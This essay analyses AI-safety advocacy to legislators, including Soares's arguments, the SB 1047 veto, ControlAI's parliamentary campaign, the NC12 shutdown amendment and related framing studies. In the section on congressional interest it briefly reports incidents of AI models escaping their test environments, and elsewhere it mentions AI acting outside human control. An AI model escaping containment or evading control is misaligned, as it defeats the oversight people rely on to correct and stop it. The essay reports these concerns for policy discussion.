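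Soares's story describes only one dinner, he isn't free to share the details, and an official who dines with people worried about AI is probably more worried than most. He has somewhat better evidence from the search for endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and at the time he wrote about this, none of the members of Congress who had praised the book in private would do so in public. This suggests officials face much the same pressure to keep quiet as their advisers do.

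Soares also says that people take a concern more seriously when the speaker treats it as obvious and sensible. Several commenters accepted part of this. One thought it a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the listener finds it contentious, because the listener starts to wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they're an idiot. That commenter recommended stating the concern plainly and signalling which parts are harder to accept. For example, it's easier to accept that AI is a huge deal than that AIs might want to take our stuff. Soares largely agreed, and said he hadn't meant that anyone should fake certainty.

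Another commenter agreed that people shouldn't sound ashamed of their concerns, but wasn't convinced that they should always share them. Much of Soares's advice is about how to share concerns, which is a separate question from whether to share them. The dinner shows that one official was ready to hear about extinction, but an expert can't infer from it what to do with an official who hasn't thought about it and has 15 minutes.

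### What the SB 1047 veto showed

The same disagreement came up over SB 1047, a California bill that, in Soares's summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He advised the people drafting it to be much more explicit about the threat of extinction and to write rules strong enough to deal with it. They didn't, the legislature weakened the bill further before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

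A friend of Soares's who had helped to draft the bill concluded that Soares's advice had been completely wrong, because the bill was already slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson from what national politicians were saying about AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said it would set the US behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would entrench the existing tech companies. Both were talking about AI as an ordinary young industry, so in Soares's view they hadn't taken in the message about extinction. He thinks the mild remedy was part of the problem, because people who believed everyone was going to die would ask for more than annual reports.

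Soares admits that each of them could interpret the veto to fit what he already believed, so it didn't settle anything. A commenter argued that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and that it was hard to see who would have switched to supporting it, least of all the companies and investors who had lobbied for the veto. Soares replied that he remembered saying at the time that a bill aimed directly at extinction would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he acknowledged that this might be hindsight.

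The commenter is probably right about the votes, but the fate of a bill that didn't mention extinction can't show whether Soares is right about the conversation. His friend later said that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of what people could say in politics, and added that even if plain speaking works in 2025, it may not have been the right choice in 2023.

### Suspicion of hidden agendas

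In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Three senators leading on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, and a fourth had one who came straight from OpenAI.

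Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction" and feared it would use up Congress's short attention span. Politico also found that a RAND researcher had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers and asked recipients of an email to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because it wasn't final.

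Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. Open Philanthropy denied that money motivated it. But one of its 2022 documents had said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, alongside a commitment to ideological diversity.

Similar attacks have continued, now mostly from the right. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* again described Horizon's funding and linked its fellows to chip export controls. It also reported that nine fellows had gone to Republican offices and six to Democratic ones, and that some had published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. Roytburg (2025) described the claim by David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, that a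 $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" was behind public distrust of AI. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made a similar charge about groups that warn about AI.

A group that adapts its message to its audience can invite doubts about its sincerity, as Humans First did. It grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, began with supporters from left and right, and relaunched in spring 2026 as a group of grassroots conservatives under Amy Kremer, a long-time Trump ally. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) quotes a conservative publisher as saying that "you can change the wrapper on a product". Kremer replied that she had taken no money from Open Philanthropy's main funder and didn't know him. She may well be sincere, but the group's history makes that hard to prove.

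Both sides can use this record. Those who favour discretion can point out that talk of extinction now marks a speaker as part of a group that senior officials openly attack. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism". Supporters of openness can reply that much of the scandal came from the apparent concealment, and that nobody can expose an expert for a belief they have already stated. Openness does answer the charge of hiding something, if experts disclose their funders too. It doesn't help with listeners who object to the belief itself, as Venkatasubramanian did.

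### When legislators raise it themselves

The norm applies to officials who haven't asked about extinction risk, and by late 2026 Congress has fewer of them. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book, collects politicians' statements from the summer of 2025. One politician called superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Soares and Yudkowsky naturally picked statements that help their case, but the statements come from both parties.

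On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), Casar said that superintelligence could put Americans' lives at risk and that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill and that it faced long odds in a Republican Congress.

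A staffer who has to brief a member on this bill needs an opinion on extinction risk, so answering the staffer's questions now includes giving one. The staffer also needs to know whether the bill would work as written. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. An expert could share the sponsors' fear and still think this ban covers too much. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI took roughly that position when he praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

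Other members have narrower concerns. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reports on a letter that ten House members from both parties, including Lieu, sent to their leaders. The members called recent incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments "warning shots", and asked for legislation on oversight, security and transparency, especially for critical infrastructure and the financial system. An expert could answer most questions from these offices without mentioning extinction, but mentioning it would hardly shock anyone. Think tanks have also become more willing to discuss such risks. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* urges Congress to act on AI that automates AI research, which it considers a threat to the world.

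The executive branch is a much harder audience. In the week of the House letter, Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", and a week later he told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". An official who works for him takes a risk by repeating a warning about extinction, and an outside expert should probably consider that risk before emailing the official such a warning.

Political interest in AI safety has risen and fallen elsewhere too. Whittlestone, who advises a British think tank on AI policy, wrote in 2025 that the UK's "AI Safety Summit" of November 2023 had become the "AI Action Summit" by early 2025, when it met in Paris and Vance said he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. She recommends making better arguments for AI safety, finding policies that such governments want anyway, and drafting others for when interest returns. One of her examples is planning for a serious AI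 incident, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A minister who has never thought about superintelligence has good reason to want that plan. An expert who fears something worse can say so in a sentence and then help write the plan.

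## What open advocacy has achieved

ControlAI's campaign in the UK is the best-documented attempt to tell politicians plainly about extinction risk. It began in late 2024, and nearly all the figures about it come from ControlAI or people who work with it.

### How a briefing works

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps. The first is to write policies that would stop companies building superintelligence, such as a licensing system for advanced AI. The second is to tell everyone with a part in the democratic process about the danger and ask each of them to take a position. ControlAI cold-emails UK parliamentarians, briefs them, asks them to sign a statement, and then encourages them to speak publicly and act in Parliament.

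Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she explains that she first looked for members already interested in AI, but this was slow. Emailing everyone else worked better than she expected. She followed up relentlessly, and says nobody got angry and some people thanked her. A free 45-minute briefing was useful to MPs because they typically have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems.

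About 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, and one staffer told her ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". She opens by handing over the 2023 expert statement on extinction risk and showing them the names of the scientists and AI company heads who signed it. She does this rather than open by saying that AI could kill everyone, because the listener would ask how, and she doesn't think an adviser at a campaign group has the authority to convince them alone. If they suspect the companies of hype, she points to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and to employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same. She also brings polls and press cuttings, and asks what the parliamentarian is worried about.

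At the end she asks for a signature on ControlAI's statement, which says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It adds that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and that the UK should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems. An MP can sign this without personally predicting extinction, and would be asking the government to do something it had already promised.

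In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour compare the process to a company's sales funnel. They count signatures and, as a harder target, public declarations in which legislators they have briefed mention AI extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. There were 21 such declarations in the UK when they wrote. They like these measures because a new graduate can work on raising one without having to judge whether the work is going well.

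### Do politicians need persuading?

Gabriel Alfour, who came up with the plan, argued in 2026 that politicians lack information and need little persuading. He divides the work into getting attention, informing people, persuading them and getting them to act. He says ControlAI mostly skips persuasion because lawmakers already care about staying alive. Before the campaign, he says, many experts warned him that politicians couldn't hear about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation. He thinks policy groups shouldn't worry about the Overton window until they have told politicians what they fear.

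The experts Alfour described were wrong about whether politicians would listen. His claim about persuasion is weaker. About half of the unconverted people ControlAI meets don't sign, and García Martínez's account includes a good deal of persuading. One parliamentarian told her that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks. Others assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil before it could scheme against its developers. A commenter on Alfour's argument also distinguished between signing a vague statement, for which information might be enough, and passing a law that prevents companies from making a lot of money. A legislator would probably need much more convincing to vote for such a law.

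### The British record

By 5 May 2026, 125 UK legislators had signed on to ControlAI's campaign, according to an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum that lgonza co-wrote. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three staff did this work, starting with no contacts in Parliament and holding more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign signed after a meeting, up from the one in three that García Martínez reported a year earlier.

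At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so quite a few of the 125 supporters probably signed without a meeting. Emails from constituents account for an estimated five to ten signatures. In August, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* still gave the number of UK supporters as "over 125", so recruitment had probably slowed. By then, however, the group was asking its supporters to do more.

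Two debates in the House of Lords followed in January 2026. In the first, a peer asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence "poses an extinction threat to humanity" and to prevent its development in the UK (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). In the second, a peer cited the Warnock committee, whose work on IVF helped set a global standard well before the science caught up (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026).

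In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, tabled an amendment, NC12, to a government cyber security bill. He drafted it with ControlAI's input, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. The full text is in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Under the amendment, a minister could get the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, if AI had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk. The definition of that risk covers large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security, and severe harm to human life.

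MPs debated NC12 on 16 June. In Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2026), the member for Cowdenbeath and Kirkcaldy warned that superintelligent systems could act outside human control, and said, "We must be able to switch off those systems if we need to". Another MP, whose local council had suffered a £10 million cyberattack, also backed last-resort powers over data centres. Backbench amendments seldom pass unless the government accepts them. The bill then moved to the Lords, and UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that peers had tabled amendments by mid-August.

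Sobel went further on 8 September and introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, ControlAI drafted the bill, and bills from individual members very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

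The government refused to support the bill, which was due for its second reading on 13 November. But it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). If those measures appear, they may be the campaign's most useful result, though it will be hard to tell how much credit ControlAI deserves.

### Canada and the United States

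ControlAI's only staff member in Canada, who had no previous policy experience, briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year and about 100 by May 2026. More than 30 Canadian lawmakers had signed up by August. Parliamentary hearings on AI risk followed, which is a real result, although three of the witnesses worked for ControlAI and several others came from groups with similar views.

In the US, the equivalent of about one full-time ControlAI employee briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices. Miotti and colleagues say this took five months, and lgonza says about nine. Either would be a respectable pace for one person, but these figures count meetings and don't measure what the offices did next. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covers Sobel's bill together with the one from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. The similar timing doesn't show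 that ControlAI's briefings led to the American bill.

### What are the signatures worth?

In early 2026, when the campaign had 112 signatories, one critic replied to Alfour that only 35 of them were MPs. In February, 33 MPs had signed a parliamentary motion on AI, and the critic inferred that plenty of MPs dislike AI and will sign things against it. The critic then looked up five randomly chosen MPs who supported ControlAI's campaign. One had given a speech about superintelligence, but for the others the critic found either nothing on AI or comments on subjects such as deepfakes and data centres. The critic doubted that any MP ranked an AI takeover among their top five issues, and gave little weight to the Lords debates because the Lords has limited power and debates several subjects every working day.

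Alfour replied that his main point was about the experts who had said politicians couldn't hear this message. He sees signatures as the start of a series of public actions that become harder and more important. Miotti and colleagues add that each signature makes it easier for the next legislator to sign.

The events of September support ControlAI's case. Asking a prime minister to ban a technology that his government wants to regulate lightly, if at all, is a more serious commitment than signing the original statement. Sobel has written publicly that superintelligence "must be treated as a national security priority", so at least one MP seems to have made it a major concern. However, Alfour acknowledged in the same discussion that there were statements but no laws yet, and this was still true in mid-September, when Sobel had just introduced his bill.

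ControlAI also tried a more indirect approach earlier, running shorter campaigns on several subjects, including deepfakes. Alfour says the results of its early work were unclear. Another critic accused the group of exaggerating the harm from deepfakes when it mostly wanted to slow AI down. Alfour rejected the accusation, and ControlAI at least avoids that suspicion in its current campaign by stating its main fear.

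### Comparing ControlAI with other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that its recruitment of parliamentarians was among the fastest and most efficient. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on a draft. The authors disclose all of this and invite criticism.

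Their headline figure is about 94 parliamentarians a year, against 87 for the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, and 45 for Zero Hour, which wants a climate and nature law. But the figure for ControlAI includes peers and members of devolved legislatures, while the People's Pledge figure covers only MPs. Counting only MPs, with ControlAI's share estimated from the even split at Westminster, gives a different picture:

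| Campaign | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | 192 | about 5.5 years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | about 12 months | about 87 |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 |

On this measure, ControlAI is about as fast as Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. That is still pretty good for a small group working on an unfamiliar subject. The Big Ask had 120 to 150 staff and a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and its MPs only had to add their names to a motion. It also led to the Climate Change Act, and ControlAI has not achieved anything comparable yet.

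Neither the comparison nor the Penn State trial can settle whether experts should practise open advocacy or responsive advice. All nine groups in the comparison were campaigning for something, and the trial included no open advocates.

The comparison also leaves out the possible loss of trust that defenders of the norm worry about most. Just over half of the unconverted politicians who met ControlAI didn't sign. Some may have agreed with the briefing but declined for other reasons, and some may now be warier of anyone who wants to talk about AI safety. Parliamentarians, like congressional staffers, are too polite for their manner to reveal much, as García Martínez warns. Nobody has measured whether these politicians lost trust in ControlAI or in other experts. One could test this by randomly assigning offices to a briefing on extinction, an offer to answer questions, or no contact, and then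 checking months later whether they agree to meet a different AI expert.

The campaign has reached few people with executive power. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, UK ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and roughly one with ControlAI. lgonza fairly presents this as evidence of how strong the opposition is, but it also means that most of the politicians who have heard ControlAI's case can't commit the government to anything.

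### Advocates, researchers and political will

The Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit, took a similar approach in Washington. It wrote model legislation and regularly met congressional staff to argue for binding safety rules. In a series of essays in 2025, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, when it needed more advocates than researchers. In his view, the field already had workable policies, but they made no progress because too few people were pressing Congress to adopt them.

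The organisation closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Green-Lowe said the field's usual donors had declined to keep funding it, and he thought grantmakers had too little political experience to judge advocacy well. He was trying to raise money for an advocacy group at the time, so he had an obvious interest in the argument. The closure is also stronger evidence about donors than about Congress. Funders may have undervalued advocacy in general or doubted this particular group.

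ControlAI's leaders think the main obstacle is a lack of basic awareness of extinction risk, and that widespread awareness could give governments the political will to act. Miotti and colleagues expect a ban on superintelligence to require governments to give up economic and military advantages, and think officials will agree to that only if pressure comes from many parts of society at once. They also think people need to understand the extinction risk, because vague dislike of AI leads to half-measures. They estimate about a 10% chance of winning an international ban with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. These are guesses by people asking for the money, and it's hard to see how anyone could check them.

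These arguments are stronger against research that nobody uses than against advisers. Public alarm can give legislators the will to act, as it did in Congress in September 2026, but legislators still need someone to answer their questions.

### What the framing experiments tested

Three studies bear on how people respond to different descriptions of AI's dangers, and only one of them tested legislators. In a March 2026 study of 3,467 British adults by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies social movements, extinction scored just 14 out of 100 for mobilising people. This suggests that warnings about extinction are unlikely to bring large numbers of people out to protest. It is weaker evidence about private briefings, which aim to get one legislator to take a position. ControlAI's own figures suggest a similar contrast between mass campaigning and private meetings. Its British subscribers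 sent more than 10,000 emails and won perhaps five to ten signatures, while its staff needed about two meetings for each signature.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran experiments with about 10,800 members of the public in the US and the UK. They showed people headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. This is some evidence against the fear that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns about AI. But the experiments measured people's worries, and members of Congress have limited time, so the result may not carry over to a legislative agenda.

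For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) emailed thousands of US state legislators about AI policy, varying whether the message contained a story or expert information, and measured engagement by whether the offices followed up on the material. Both kinds of message drew more engagement than a plain one, and the stories worked about as well as the expert information. The emails dealt with AI's ethical and economic effects, so the study doesn't show how an office would react to a warning about extinction. It does suggest that legislators will engage with AI material they didn't ask for, and that an expert with good data should also bring an example.

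### Where the two approaches meet

Open advocates often do much of what responsive advisers recommend. PauseAI, a grassroots group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, advises volunteers to connect the subject to a legislator's priorities when they lobby. García Martínez reads a parliamentarian's past speeches before meeting them, and she tests new arguments on staffers, who ask more questions and give franker feedback.

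The NC12 amendment is the clearest example. ControlAI tells legislators that superintelligence could kill everyone, but the amendment it helped to draft never mentions extinction. The amendment would change a cyber security bill that the government had already introduced, and it deals with shutdown orders, emergency exercises and appeals to the High Court. The phrase "superintelligent AI" appears only near the end, in a list of dangers that ministers would have to cover in a report every six months. Someone who had never heard of ControlAI could have written most of the amendment to answer an MP worried about power cuts.
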